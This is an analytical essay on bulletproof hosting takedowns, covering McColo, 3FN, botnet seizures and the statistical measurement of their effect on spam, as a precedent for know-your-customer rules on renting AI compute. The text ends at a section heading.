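# Lessons from bulletproof hosting takedowns for know-your-customer rules on compute

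## Bulletproof hosting, takedowns and identity checks on compute customers

A bulletproof host is a company that rents out servers or network space and deliberately ignores abuse complaints and legal requests. Its customers run phishing sites that imitate banks, shops for stolen card data, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and botnets (large groups of infected computers controlled through a command-and-control server). Ordinary hosting companies also carry some of this material, often because someone has broken into a customer's website, but they remove it when they hear about it, while bulletproof hosts promise their customers that they won't. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, in *"Bulletproof" hosting providers* (2025), calls the term "bulletproof" "pure marketing" because these firms are as open to disruption as any other, and notes that a single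 one can serve hundreds of criminals.

That concentration attracts governments. Since 2008 network operators, police and finance ministries have disconnected, raided and sanctioned such hosts, and researchers have counted spam, malware and botnets before and after. A similar problem has now come up with compute, the processing power of specialised AI chips. Developers of advanced AI models need a great deal of it, and many rent it. Several governments and researchers want the sellers to identify their customers, a requirement known in banking as a know-your-customer (KYC) rule. The hosting cases offer nearly two decades of evidence on attempts to keep determined people from renting computers.

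### The suppliers behind a criminal service

An online shop for stolen card numbers depends on several suppliers. A registrar sells it a domain name under an ending such as .uk, which a registry runs. The shop needs a server with an IP address, the number other machines use to find it. Someone has to house and power the server, and an upstream provider, a larger network, has to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. The shop also needs a way to take payments from customers and pay its suppliers.

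| Supplier | What it provides | How it can be cut | Likely replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar or registry | Domain name | Suspension of the name | A new name, perhaps from another registrar |
| Host | Server | Removal of the site, seizure of the machine | Another host |
| Address broker | IP addresses | Withdrawal of the lease | Another broker |
| Upstream provider | Connection to the internet | Disconnection | A reseller or a front company with its own connection |
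| Data centre | Space, power, cabling | End of the contract, police raid | Rack space elsewhere |
| Payment service | Card processing, transfers | Closure or freezing of the account | Another account, or cryptocurrency |

Some bulletproof hosts own nearly all of their infrastructure. *The anatomy of bulletproof hosting* (Arnold, 2025), written for the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus, describes a long-running Dutch firm whose staff owned the data centre, the hardware and a block of addresses that hardly changed. Most of the hosts that Spamhaus tracks now use a separate company for each function. Arnold compares the firm with another Dutch host, now defunct, that rented rack space in someone else's data centre, leased addresses from several brokers, bought its connection through a reseller and traded through a US shell company with anonymous directors.

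Splitting up the business helps a bulletproof host deflect complaints. The data centre refers the investigator to the tenant of the rack, who refers them to the owner of the server. The owner says it only rents out virtual machines and has nothing on the customer beyond an email address and a cryptocurrency wallet. The upstream provider says it only carries packets. Some of these people may be telling the truth, and others may be the host under another name. Spamhaus knows of legal requests to one supplier that reached the operators under investigation.

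Bulletproof hosts can replace some components quickly. According to *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a host can get a new autonomous system number, which identifies a network in internet routing, within two to five business days and then move its old addresses under it. Arnold reports that hosts also switch addresses, which he calls "IP broker hopping", and concludes that seizing any single component is unlikely to stop a host for good. Some of the table's six entries are therefore better targets than others. A supplier is worth targeting if it is a chokepoint, meaning that many offenders need the service and few firms offer it. Address leasing is not currently a chokepoint. Not every host switches addresses readily, however, and Arnold mentions a US-based one so attached to its rented addresses that it bought them from the broker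 in August 2025.

Many criminals also manage without a bulletproof host. *Taking Down Websites to Prevent Crime* (Hutchings, Clayton and Anderson, 2016) reports that, according to one takedown company, about 80% of phishing attacks were hosted on hacked legitimate websites, with the rest split between free and paid hosting. Shutting down every bulletproof host would therefore leave most of that phishing in place.

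### Who can order a takedown

A takedown is any action that removes a host, domain or control server from use. The most common form, "notice and takedown", needs no legal power. Anyone can write to a hosting company or registrar, point to a breach of its terms of service and ask it to act. Hutchings and her co-authors, then at Cambridge, interviewed 24 people who did takedown work or received the requests, and who together reported about 1.3 million takedowns. Commercial firms working for banks and other targets accounted for 78% of these, and the police for 0.2%. They warn that organisations count takedowns differently, but no plausible recount would close a gap that large.

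Police do poorly at takedowns partly because companies ask them for more. One officer said that registrars wanted a court order for about 80% of police requests. An order binds only within the court's jurisdiction, and a formal request to another country can take three months, while a new phishing site can be up within minutes or hours of the old one's removal. One reason the UK government gave for new legislation was that most registries and registrars are abroad and will not act without an order. The resulting Act became law in April 2026 and is summarised in *UK Crime and Policing Act*, an explainer by Nominet, the .uk registry. The Act lets police, tax, financial and gambling investigators ask a judge to suspend a domain name for up to 12 months, with extensions. They must show that the name is being or will be used for serious crime, that the case has a link to the UK (or involves unlicensed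 gambling), that suspension is necessary and proportionate, and that a voluntary request would fail or would harm the investigation. The Act contains parallel powers over IP addresses, and the Home Office expected to bring the powers into force by the end of November 2026.

An upstream provider can disconnect a whole host on its own authority, as the providers of the US host McColo did in 2008. It needs only a contract that allows it and a reason to drop the customer. CISA wants to make this routine. It suggests that internet providers agree on a common code and block a network's malicious address ranges for a set period, such as 90 days, renewing the block until the network has removed the abusers.

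Seizing servers requires police in the country where they are located. On 12 November 2025, Dutch police seized about 250 servers from data centres in The Hague and Zoetermeer, which also took thousands of virtual servers offline, according to TechRadar's *Bulletproof hosting service shut down in massive police sting*.

Where police cannot reach the machines, governments have turned to sanctions, which do not directly take anything offline. A week after the Dutch raid, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, a host based in St Petersburg. A US listing freezes the target's US assets, and banks that deal with the target risk being sanctioned themselves, according to heise's *Bulletproof Hosting Providers Targeted by Law Enforcement*. This puts pressure on suppliers and payment services, but the host may change its name. The same round of measures covered a British-registered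 front company that Aeza, another Russian host, was using to evade sanctions imposed that July, according to The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support*.

### What a know-your-customer rule asks of a seller

All of these measures come after the criminal has become a customer, whereas a KYC rule puts a duty on the seller before or during the sale. Banks have the longest experience with such rules. According to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), US law requires banks to run a customer identification programme, assess the risk each customer carries, check the risky ones more closely, verify the real owners behind companies, monitor customers continuously, and report suspicious activity to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit.

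Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reports rose sharply, but so did evasion. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers split larger sums into amounts below that threshold, a practice known as structuring. The system is also expensive. US financial firms spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022, according to an industry estimate.

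Applied to compute, the duties fall under five headings. The seller would first verify the customer's *identity* by checking its proof of incorporation, registered address and list of directors against government registers. It would also establish *ownership*, which under the US definition that Egan and Heim adopt covers anyone with substantial control or at least a 25% stake. The customer would describe its *intended use* in general terms and name anyone to whom it sublets. The seller would keep *records* and have grounds for *refusal*, for instance if the customer is on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions.

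Intended use is hard to check because a cloud company, unlike a bank looking at a transfer, often cannot see what its customer is computing. Some companies sell "confidential" services designed so that they can't look. Egan and Heim would rely on what the seller already knows from billing and the order: how many chips, how they are connected, and for how many hours. Refusing a customer is easier than with physical goods, because a seller can switch off rented access at any time but cannot take back an exported chip.

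Proposals differ over which customers to check. Egan and Heim would cover only those who buy enough compute to train the most advanced models, a small number of firms. They expect some customers to split large projects into smaller ones to stay below the threshold, as bank customers did. A 2024 draft rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, would cover more customers. It would require American companies that rent out servers to verify every foreign customer, make sure their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who train large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks.

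### Three quantities, and a trap

Three quantities matter in judging whether these measures work. The size of the fall is how far measured abuse drops after an intervention. Recovery time is how long abuse takes to return to its earlier level. Displacement is abuse that moves to another provider, place or method without an equal fall in the total.

One of them alone can mislead. For example, in a hypothetical region, four hosts carry all 1,000 botnet control servers, and the authorities shut down host A.

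| Host | Before | One week after | Ten weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 300 | 350 | 450 |
| C | 200 | 230 | 330 |
| D | 100 | 120 | 220 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |

The fall at host A was 100% and permanent, but the total fell by only 30% in the first week and was back to its original level by the tenth. Anyone who watched only host A would wrongly report a complete success. If *F* is the fall at the target and *d* is the share of it that reappears elsewhere, the net fall is *F* × (1 − *d*). In the first week *d* is 100/400, or 25%, so the net fall is 400 × 0.75 = 300 servers. By the tenth week *d* is 100% and the net fall is zero. If the total climbed back in a straight line, the operation still spared the region about 1,350 server-weeks of botnet control, a little under 3% of a normal year's 52,000. Whether that justifies the cost depends on how cheaply the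 authorities can repeat the operation.

The local figure is easier to collect, and people in the field use it. One police officer told Hutchings and her colleagues that a good measure of effectiveness was whether malicious websites moved away from UK providers. By that standard, closing host A still counts as a success in week ten. The researchers point out that such a move may even do harm if the sites settle in countries less likely to answer requests.

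Even a regional total can be misleading. Offenders who change method may drop out of the data. Arnold notes that criminal domains regularly move behind large content delivery networks, which sit between a website and its visitors and hide where the site is hosted. The total may also have been rising or falling anyway. If the total in the example had been on course to reach 1,100 by week ten, then 1,000 is 9% lower than expected, a drop that a simple before-and-after comparison misses.

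Raw counts are also a poor guide to which host deserves attention. Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues (2017), in *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?*, modelled the number of phishing domains at 45,358 hosting providers and explained 84% of the variation with structural features such as size and type of business. Host B ends up with the most control servers in the table, but it may simply be the biggest host. Phishing sites are mostly on hacked accounts, though, so the 84% figure applies to ordinary hosts whose services are abused and is less informative about firms that seek criminal customers.

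### Why compare hosting with compute

US policy linked the two subjects before researchers did. Identity checks on cloud customers entered US policy with the White House's *Executive Order 13984* (2021), which concerned hackers and did not mention AI. In the order, President Trump complained that foreign attackers rented American servers, moved to new ones before investigators could get legal process, and hid behind foreign resellers. The Bureau of Industry and Security repeated the complaint in its 2024 draft rule and added large-scale AI training to the same paragraph. CISA has since urged internet providers to run their own KYC checks, including a one-cent payment to confirm a new customer's bank details, to make it harder for bulletproof hosts to lease from them.

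Advocates of compute rules have mostly looked to banking for precedent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls KYC for compute "a natural extension of its success in finance". That is generous, since banks largely ignored KYC until the fines began. Hosting is arguably a closer precedent, because hosting companies also rent out computing and evaders already use resellers and shell companies. Some commenters on the 2021 plans told the Commerce Department that the checks would fail because malicious actors were savvy enough to get round them. Evidence from hosting can be used to quantify that kind of prediction.

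The analogy between bulletproof hosting and compute could fail in several ways. A large training run needs thousands of scarce chips in one place for weeks, unlike a control server, which is cheap and can run almost anywhere. Bulletproof hosts want their criminal customers, whereas the biggest cloud companies have reputations and government contracts to lose. Spam is also easy to count, but nobody has a comparable daily tally of the training runs that a know-your-customer rule prevented, so the three quantities that can be measured for hosting may be much harder to measure for compute.

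## What happened to spam when single hosts were cut off

Most of the early evidence on takedowns is about spam, because every mail server receives it and many count it. The best-documented case is McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California, whose two upstream providers disconnected it on 11 November 2008. Spam worldwide fell by more than half within hours, and most counts had returned to their old level about four months later.

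### McColo and its customers

According to Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust*, whoever controlled McColo was in Moscow, although its servers, internet addresses and connections were American. Its customers included fake pharmacies, sites with child sexual abuse images, and scam sites that told visitors their computers were infected and asked for money. One server held details of more than 500,000 stolen bank and card accounts, according to Computerworld's *Hosting firm shutdown forces botnets to relocate* (2008).

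McColo's own machines sent little of the spam. McColo housed control servers for several botnets, and the infected home and office computers in those botnets sent most of it. Stewart (2009), then head of malware research at the security firm SecureWorks, explains that botnet owners and spammers were usually different people. The owner rented out the botnet through a simple web interface, and a spammer could easily switch to a rival owner's botnet.

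A few botnets sent most of the spam. *Studying Spamming Botnets Using Botlab* (John, Moshchuk and colleagues, 2009) describes how a University of Washington team ran captured copies of spam-sending programs in isolation, recorded what they tried to send, and matched it by subject line with the mail arriving at the university's roughly 200,000 addresses. In spring 2008 six botnets accounted for 79% of the university's spam, and one of them, Srizbi, for 35%. Srizbi, Rustock, Mega-D and Pushdo (also called Cutwail) all had control servers in the same range of internet addresses, and McColo hosted many of those servers. Some of the programs were crude. The team's copy of Rustock contained the address of a single control server, which did not change in 164 days.

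Security researchers had complained about McColo for two years. Paul Ferguson of Trend Micro told Computerworld that the company "played a shell game" and at most moved a domain to a new address. Then Brian Krebs of the Washington Post spent four months collecting researchers' evidence and took it to the firms that carried McColo's traffic. Both Hurricane Electric and Global Crossing stopped carrying it, without a court order or a police request. *How Can So Much Spam Come From One Place?* (Krebs, 2008) cites a federal official who said investigators had struggled to build a case against McColo that would convince a jury.

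Hurricane Electric said it had not acted sooner because it watched the public blocklists, which list addresses known to send spam. Control servers send no spam, so they never appear on such lists. But Spamhaus, which compiles some of the most widely used blocklists, had been warning about McColo for several years.

### The reconnection and the stranded bots

McColo's servers were still in their racks in San Jose, so the company needed only a new connection to get back online. On Saturday 15 November it got one through Giglinx, a bandwidth reseller, which linked it to a San Jose node of the Swedish-based carrier Telia. Spamhaus saw McColo's bots sending spam again while the link was up. Telia cut the connection after complaints. Spamhaus reported that this happened within hours, while FireEye, a security company, reported that it happened on the Sunday.

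FireEye estimated that in that short window Rustock's operators regained control of between 10,000 and 15,000 of their roughly 100,000 machines, which they told to take orders from a server in Russia instead. The rest could still only try to contact McColo addresses that no longer worked.

Srizbi had a fallback in case its servers were lost. When a bot could not reach its controller, it used a built-in algorithm to generate a list of domain names and tried each one until something answered. The list changed every three days. Anyone who knew the algorithm could work out the next names, and the first to register one could command every stranded bot that tried it. *Massive botnet returns from the dead, starts spamming* (Keizer, 2008) reports that FireEye reverse-engineered the program and registered a couple of hundred of the names, which kept the criminals out for about two weeks, until FireEye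 decided it could not afford to continue. The criminals then registered the five names in the next cycle, and late on 25 November the bots began connecting to new servers in Estonia, which updated their software and told them to send spam in Russian.

The revival was incomplete, although it looked full and the press reported it that way. According to The Register (2008), some 100,000 infected machines could reach the new servers for about 13 hours. In January 2009 Stewart wrote that Srizbi had still not recovered and might be finished.

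Srizbi had been much bigger than that. *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet* (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009) estimated its size from two mail systems, one at the University of Wisconsin in Madison and one at a mid-sized company in Tokyo. Srizbi used its own network driver with unusual settings, so the researchers could recognise an infected machine from the first packet of its connection. If *A* machines contact the first site in a day, *B* contact the second and *C* contact both, the total is roughly *A* × *B* / *C*. With 100, 50 and 10, for example, the estimate would be 500. For April 2008 the method gave 210,000 to 275,000 active machines a day. It assumes that a machine seen at one site is no more likely than any other to contact the second. The busiest machines probably contacted both, so the true number was probably higher.

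### Why the measured fall ranges from 5% to 90%

Spamhaus counted about 60% fewer attempts to deliver spam after the cut-off, and noted that others had reported drops of between 5% and 90% for the same event. The figures differ because observers measured from different starting dates, counted at different stages of filtering, and monitored different mailboxes.

The estimated fall in spam depends heavily on the starting date, as figures from the email security company IronPort show. *Host of Internet Spam Groups is Cut Off* (Krebs, 2008) reports that IronPort put the fall at 66% on the evening of the cut-off. In Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* (2008), IronPort compared the new rate of 112 billion messages a day with October's average of 190 billion, a fall of 41%. By Thursday, it put the fall at 58%, measured from Monday. Spam volumes varied widely from day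 to day before the cut-off, so the fall from a busy Monday differs from the fall from October's average.

The highest figures have a bigger problem because they are measured from dates before McColo went down. ITPro's *Worldwide spam spewing server taken down* reports a fall of 35% to 50% at most companies and 80% at one, Marshal, but Marshal was counting from the beginning of November. An operator who signed as mike (2008) told a network engineers' mailing list that spam attempts at his small provider had fallen 90%, from about 400,000 a day to under 40,000. He was counting from 5 November and posted about six hours after McColo went down, so the shutdown can hardly account for most of that fall.

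The low figures have a different cause. Most mail systems filter spam in stages, starting with quick checks such as a blocklist and reading the message last. Spamhaus suspected that the low percentages came from people who counted spam after the blocklist. Suppose a provider receives 1,000 spam messages a minute, 700 of them from McColo's botnets, and its blocklist stops 95% of the botnet messages and half of the others. If McColo's disconnection stops 600 of the 700, spam falls by 60% when counted before the blocklist but by only about 16% when counted after it.

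| Spam messages per minute (hypothetical) | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery attempts | 1,000 | 400 | 60% |
| Stopped by the blocklist | 815 | 245 | 70% |
| Passed to the next filter | 185 | 155 | 16% |

Spam attempts fell by 60%, but the spam that got past the blocklist fell by 16%. The blocklist went from stopping 82% of spam to stopping 61%, although it had not changed, because the senders it was best at recognising had stopped sending.

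*How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) analysed incoming mail at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers for the seven weeks from 6 October to 24 November 2008. Where the provider used a blocklist, the mail it blocked fell by a larger proportion than spam as a whole. Mail to addresses that did not exist fell further still, from as many as 900,000 messages on some days to around 50,000. A company would therefore have seen a smaller benefit in its staff's inboxes than on the servers that receive its mail.

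Clayton's evidence for this is narrow. The provider applied those two checks to only a few of its customers, and it was adjusting the blocklist during the study, so his blocklist data was usable only for the first half of November. Across all customers, the early checks together removed between 32% and 56% of spam before the cut-off, depending on the day, and about 43% afterwards. The early checks as a group did not clearly become less effective, even if the blocklist did.

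The last source of variation is that botnets did not all target the same people. John and colleagues estimated that no two of the botnets they compared shared more than 28% of their address lists. In March and April 2008, Srizbi sent 35% of the spam at the University of Washington, but Mori and colleagues attributed only 13% to 15% of Madison's spam to it. Some of that gap may come from method, since one team matched subject lines and the other matched network settings. But Mori's team used the same technique at the Tokyo company, where Srizbi's share ran from 30% to 45%, so method cannot explain the difference between Tokyo and Madison. The team guesses that Srizbi's share depended on how spammers had collected each organisation's addresses.

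### Four months to recover, or six, or more

*Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009) reports that spam volumes began to climb after two weeks. eWeek's *Mega-D Botnet on the Comeback* reports that in December Marshal's successor company, Marshal8e6, found that spam had doubled from its low point but was still only about 40% of the September level. At the University of Washington, spam was around 80% of the old level by February 2009.

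Sources disagree about the date of full recovery. MessageLabs, a filtering company owned by Symantec, put it in February. Google, which ran the large filtering service Postini, had forecast the end of January, but its weekly average did not reach the old level until the second half of March, according to eWeek. Two of the sites that Mori and colleagues followed differed even more. Spam at a Japanese research network was nearly back to normal in April 2009. At the Tokyo company it was still about half its peak in March, and the company's network operator said it remained lower in early May, almost six months after the shutdown.

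The monthly counts from Tokyo also give a rough idea of displacement. Between April and July 2008 the company received an average of 22.0 million spam messages a month, of which Srizbi sent 8.8 million. Between January and March 2009 the average was 12.0 million, with 0.6 million from Srizbi. Srizbi's collapse therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the fall, and spam from everyone else was slightly lower than before. Any botnets that had taken over Srizbi's work were not yet sending much of it to this company. The team had no data from the company between August and December, when the shutdown took place, so some of the change could have happened before the shutdown.

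Spammers had clearly moved to botnets that did not depend on McColo, which Stewart saw sending much more spam soon after the cut-off. Cutwail's output rose, and Xarvester, a minor botnet at the start of 2008, became one of the biggest. The damage to Srizbi was nearly complete and lasted, but overall spam recovered because Srizbi's customers could rent from someone else.

The shutdown had a substantial benefit even though spam recovered in four months. If spam fell by 60% to 70% and then rose in a straight line back to its old level over 120 days, the shutdown prevented 36 to 42 days' worth of normal spam, or about seven or eight trillion messages at IronPort's October rate. Achieving this took a newspaper investigation and two cancelled contracts.

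### Atrivo, 3FN and Real Host

Three similar hosts went offline within an eleven-month period, but none of the closures reduced spam nearly as much as McColo's. Atrivo, a Californian host also called Intercage, went down on 20 September 2008, seven weeks before McColo. Spamhaus had dealt with more than 350 incidents of criminal hosting on Atrivo's networks in three years, according to a statement posted on NANOG, the North American network operators' mailing list. 3FN, legally named Pricewert, lost its connections in early June 2009 after the US Federal Trade Commission sued it. Real Host, in Riga, lost its upstream providers on 1 August 2009.

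| Host | Fall in total spam | Time to recover | Spam prevented, in days of normal volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrivo | Noticeable, no volume figure | 3 days | At most 1.5 |
| McColo | 60–70% | About 4 months | 36–42 |
| 3FN | 15% | About 1 week | 0.5 |
| Real Host | 38% | 3 days | 0.6 |

The last column assumes that spam recovered in a straight line in every case. The figure for Atrivo also assumes that spam stopped completely, which it didn't. The three days for Atrivo come from IronPort. The 3FN row uses Marshal8e6's numbers, from SC Media's *Pricewert shutdown brought only short-lived drop in spam*, and the Real Host row uses MessageLabs' numbers, from Virus Bulletin's *Take-down of rogue ISP sees temporary drop in spam levels* (2009).

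Other observers saw larger effects in two of these cases. MessageLabs reported that spam's share of email fell by 8.1% between August and September 2008, to 70.1%, and attributed much of the fall to Atrivo's disconnection, according to Help Net Security's *Intercage demise linked to 8 percent decline in spam*. If the 8.1 is in percentage points, the ratio of spam to legitimate email fell by about a third for the month. A three-day dip could not do that even if spam had stopped altogether. Either spam to MessageLabs' customers stayed low for longer than spam to IronPort's, or something else reduced spam that September.

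Estimates of the effect of cutting off 3FN differ partly because Google measured the volume of spam, while MessageLabs again measured its share of all email. Google recorded a 30% fall in volume, then a 14% rise from the low point by the end of June, according to a news story carried by Packet Storm. By then, spam would have been about a fifth below its old level, and the cutoff would have prevented roughly six days' worth of normal spam. MessageLabs found June's share unchanged at around 90.4%, but the share barely moves when spam is so dominant. If 90 of every 100 messages are spam and 30% of the spam disappears, 63 of the remaining 73 are still spam, or 86%. Averaged over a month that included a partial recovery, even a large fall in volume could be hard to see in the share.

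Closing 3FN had only a small effect on spam, even though it was legally the most thorough of the four closures and there was no weekend reconnection. The FTC (2010) had told the court that 3FN's senior staff discussed botnet configuration with the people who ran the botnets, and that the company moved criminal customers to other addresses it controlled when complaints came in. A preliminary injunction required the upstream providers and data centres to stop serving 3FN. The court later made the ban permanent, ordered the company to hand over $1.08 million and appointed a receiver to sell its servers.

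The 3FN shutdown hardly changed the total volume of spam reaching a Spamhaus spamtrap (a set of addresses that exist only to attract spam), because 3FN mainly hosted one spam botnet, Cutwail. Spamhaus' *Impact on Cutwail of 3FN shutdown* (2009) includes graphs from the trap in which spam from Cutwail's newer version disappears completely for two periods of more than eight hours. By 9 June it was back to about a quarter of its former volume, using new control servers at other providers. The McColo shutdown had caused an obvious drop in spam because it damaged the top five or six botnets at once. The earlier closure of Atrivo may have contributed to that concentration of botnets at McColo, since investigators told Spamhaus that many of McColo's control servers had moved there from Atrivo.

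MessageLabs had a more pessimistic explanation. According to *Botnet Blight*, it said Cutwail was working again a few hours after 3FN closed, and concluded that spammers had learned from McColo to keep backup control servers. Google's analysts also thought that spammers were rebuilding in ways meant to survive another McColo. But Cutwail is a poor example of learning, because it was hard to dislodge even before McColo went down. Earlier in 2008, the University of Washington team had watched a single copy of it contact 96 control servers in 59 days, while Rustock used one. Stewart listed Cutwail among the few big botnets that McColo's closure barely affected. The botnets that the closure hurt most had been unusually easy to dislodge.

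### What one event can establish

A before-and-after study can show that a shutdown caused the immediate fall in spam, and the evidence for McColo is about as strong as it can be without an experiment. Spam dropped within minutes of the disconnection at sites on several continents. Legitimate mail at Clayton's British provider stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 million messages on most weekdays throughout, which rules out a general lull in email or a counting error. McColo's reconnection four days later was an accidental second test. Its bots started sending when the link came back, and the operators lost contact with them again when Telia cut it.

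The recovery is harder to interpret. Spam might have grown if McColo had stayed online, since IronPort normally saw a large spike at that time of year, and in that case a return to the old level would be only a partial recovery. Google's figures suggest modest growth over a longer period, with spam in the second quarter of 2009 only 6% higher than a year earlier, but the McColo and 3FN shutdowns may have lowered the 2009 figure. With one event there is no way to separate the trend from the effect of the shutdown.

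Spam counts also leave out most of what McColo hosted. Nobody published similar counts over time for its stolen card data or its child abuse sites, and those customers may have found new hosts within hours or given up. Spamhaus worried about two other harms that spam totals would miss. Botnet owners would have to infect new computers to replace the ones they had lost, and any police investigation of McColo's customers would have lost track of them.

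McColo was also not a typical host. Researchers and a reporter spent months on it because so much spam ran through it, and its 60% figure is a bad forecast of what closing another host would do. The other three closures suggest relief closer to a few days, but those hosts were notorious too, and different companies measured the effects in different units. Estimating the effect of an ordinary takedown would require measuring many takedowns in the same way and comparing them with a modelled trend.

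## Comparing many takedowns over several years

Researchers have made that kind of comparison for two criminal businesses, spam botnets and websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. They fit a statistical model to several years of weekly counts, estimate what each count would have been without a takedown, and treat the difference from the actual count as the takedown's effect. Social scientists call this an interrupted time series.

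### How the models work

In its simplest form the model is:

ln *E*(*t*) = *a* + *b* × *t* + *s*(*t*) + *d* × *I*(*t*)

Here *E*(*t*) is the expected number of attacks in week *t*, *a* is the starting level, *b* is the weekly growth and *s*(*t*) adjusts for the time of year. *I*(*t*) is 1 in weeks when the takedown has an effect and 0 otherwise, and *d* is the size of that effect. Because the left-hand side is a logarithm, the effects multiply. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) estimated *d* at −0.393 for an FBI operation against attack-selling websites in December 2018. Attacks therefore ran at *e*^−0.393, or about 0.675, times the number expected without the takedown, a fall of 32%.

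Collier's team estimated *b* at 0.010, or growth of about 1% a week, so a count that stayed flat for ten weeks would show up as a fall of nearly 10% relative to that trend.

In that version the effect switches off after a set number of weeks. Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, let it fade or reverse by giving each week after the takedown its own coefficient:

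ln *W*(*t*) = *β* × ln *W*(*t* − 1) + *X*(*t*) + *c*₀ × *B*(*t*) + *c*₁ × *B*(*t* − 1) + … + *c*₆ × *B*(*t* − 6)

*W*(*t*) is the spam level in week *t*, which depends mostly on the level the week before. *X*(*t*) represents other influences, and *B*(*t* − *j*) is 1 if the takedown happened *j* weeks earlier. The change in the first week is *e*^*c*₀ − 1, and the total change by the sixth week is *e* raised to the sum of all seven coefficients, minus 1. If *c*₀ were −0.20 and the other six summed to +0.35, spam would fall by 18% in the first week and end up 16% higher.

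Both versions assume that nothing else important happened in the same weeks. Collier's team also added an effect to its model wherever attacks dropped significantly below the expected number. This makes the effects look a little more certain than they are, because the team used the same data to choose the dates and to test the effects.

### Twelve botnet takedowns

Edwards and colleagues studied spam from January 2005 to December 2014, using data from a single spamtrap that received more than 127 billion messages from 440 million internet addresses. They traced the senders to 260 internet providers in 60 countries, then divided the number of spam-sending addresses at each provider by its number of customers. They call this ratio "wickedness", and it is closer to an infection rate than to a volume of spam.

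Wickedness could jump sharply, and at one Pakistani provider it rose more than 800-fold in a single week in April 2011. The team therefore used an error distribution that allows for extreme weeks, so that a few spikes would not dominate the estimates. The model also included national income per head, the provider's position in the network, spam levels elsewhere in the region and a rough estimate of malicious traffic arriving from other providers. Its coefficients could change in December 2010 and June 2012, the two dates that fitted the data best.

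The model explains 98% of the variation in wickedness, but only 58% without the previous week's level. In his dissertation, *Evidence-based Cybersecurity*, Edwards (2016) re-estimated the model 10,000 times on a random two-thirds of the providers and predicted the remaining third about equally well. This is a good test of how the model handles ordinary weeks, but a weaker test of the takedown estimates, because each takedown happened only once.

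| Takedown | Date | Method | Change in first week | Change by week six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McColo | Nov 2008 | Disconnection | −17.4% | +44.6% |
| Mariposa | Dec 2009 | Takeover of control servers | +35.8% | +34.8% |
| Waledac | Mar 2010 | Disconnection | Not significant | −3.5% |
| Spamit.com | Oct 2010 | Closed itself | Not significant | +6.1% |
| Bredolab (with Spamit.com) | Oct 2010 | Seizure and arrest | −11.8% | −17.2% |
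| Rustock | Mar 2011 | Seizure | −20.2% | −13.9% |
| Coreflood (with Rustock) | Apr 2011 | Disconnection | −7.3% | +13.8% |
| Kelihos | Sep 2011 | Disconnection | +6.4% | +31.6% |
| Kelihos variant | Apr 2012 | Disconnection | Not significant | +30.1% |
| Hermes-Carberp | Jun 2012 | Arrest | +21.4% | +9.0% |
| Grum (with Hermes-Carberp) | Jul 2012 | Disconnection | −11.3% | +49.4% |
| Virut | Jan 2013 | Disconnection | −21.7% | +113.8% |

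Wickedness fell in the first week after six of the twelve takedowns, and it was still lower in the sixth week in only three cases. Edwards and colleagues say in their abstract that most takedowns helped in the short term, but six of twelve is only half.

The largest lasting falls in wickedness followed the takedowns of Rustock and Bredolab, and in both cases police physically seized servers. Rustock had lost control servers when McColo went down, but its operators rebuilt. The seizure in March 2011 then cut wickedness by a fifth in the first week. Two cases are too few to conclude that seizure works better than disconnection, and Edwards and colleagues caution that the method may not be the reason for the larger falls.

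The lasting effect of the Rustock takedown is also less certain than it looks. The Coreflood takedown came four weeks later, inside Rustock's six-week window, so the model cannot separate their effects. Its combined estimate for the two is a 13.8% rise by late May. Spam had also begun a steady decline in December 2010, three months before the Rustock seizure. Microsoft attributed the 2011 decline to better filtering as well as the Rustock and Cutwail takedowns. Edwards and colleagues think other measures, such as filtering and pressure on the banks that handled spammers' card payments, probably did more than takedowns to reduce spam over the decade.

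The individual percentages are somewhat doubtful. In the model, wickedness is up 45% six weeks after McColo's takedown, when the filtering company Marshal8e6 was still counting less than half of September's spam. Some of the difference may come from counting senders instead of messages, although Edwards and colleagues say that messages per customer gave essentially the same results. A more likely explanation is that the model has no term for the time of year. Spam usually rose before Christmas, so the six weeks after McColo's takedown in mid-November probably include an ordinary seasonal increase. Mariposa's takedown was also recorded near Christmas, on 24 December, and the botnet's operators regained control soon afterwards.

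The trap is another limitation. Its trend matched Spamhaus' figures from 2010 to mid-2012 but diverged afterwards. The largest rises in the table, which followed the Grum and Virut takedowns, come from this later period. Wickedness was also lower then, so the same increase in infected machines produced a larger percentage rise.

### What the six-week figure means

In this study, Edwards and colleagues looked for changes in spam attributable to each takedown and found no significant new ones after the sixth week. A takedown can therefore keep changing the level of spam for up to six weeks, and spam can then stay at its new level. Other researchers often cite the study for a different claim, that takedowns wear off in six weeks. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021), for example, summarises it as finding that the effect of most takedowns is minimal after that time.

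After nine of the twelve takedowns in the table, wickedness in the sixth week differed by more than 10% from the level the model predicted without a takedown, and it was usually higher. The model's coefficient on the previous week's level is 0.994 for the years up to 2010, which implies that such a shift would take about 115 weeks to shrink by half if nothing else changed. The study doesn't give a recovery time, so using it to justify repeat takedowns every six weeks would be a misreading.

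### Falls in one country, rises in another

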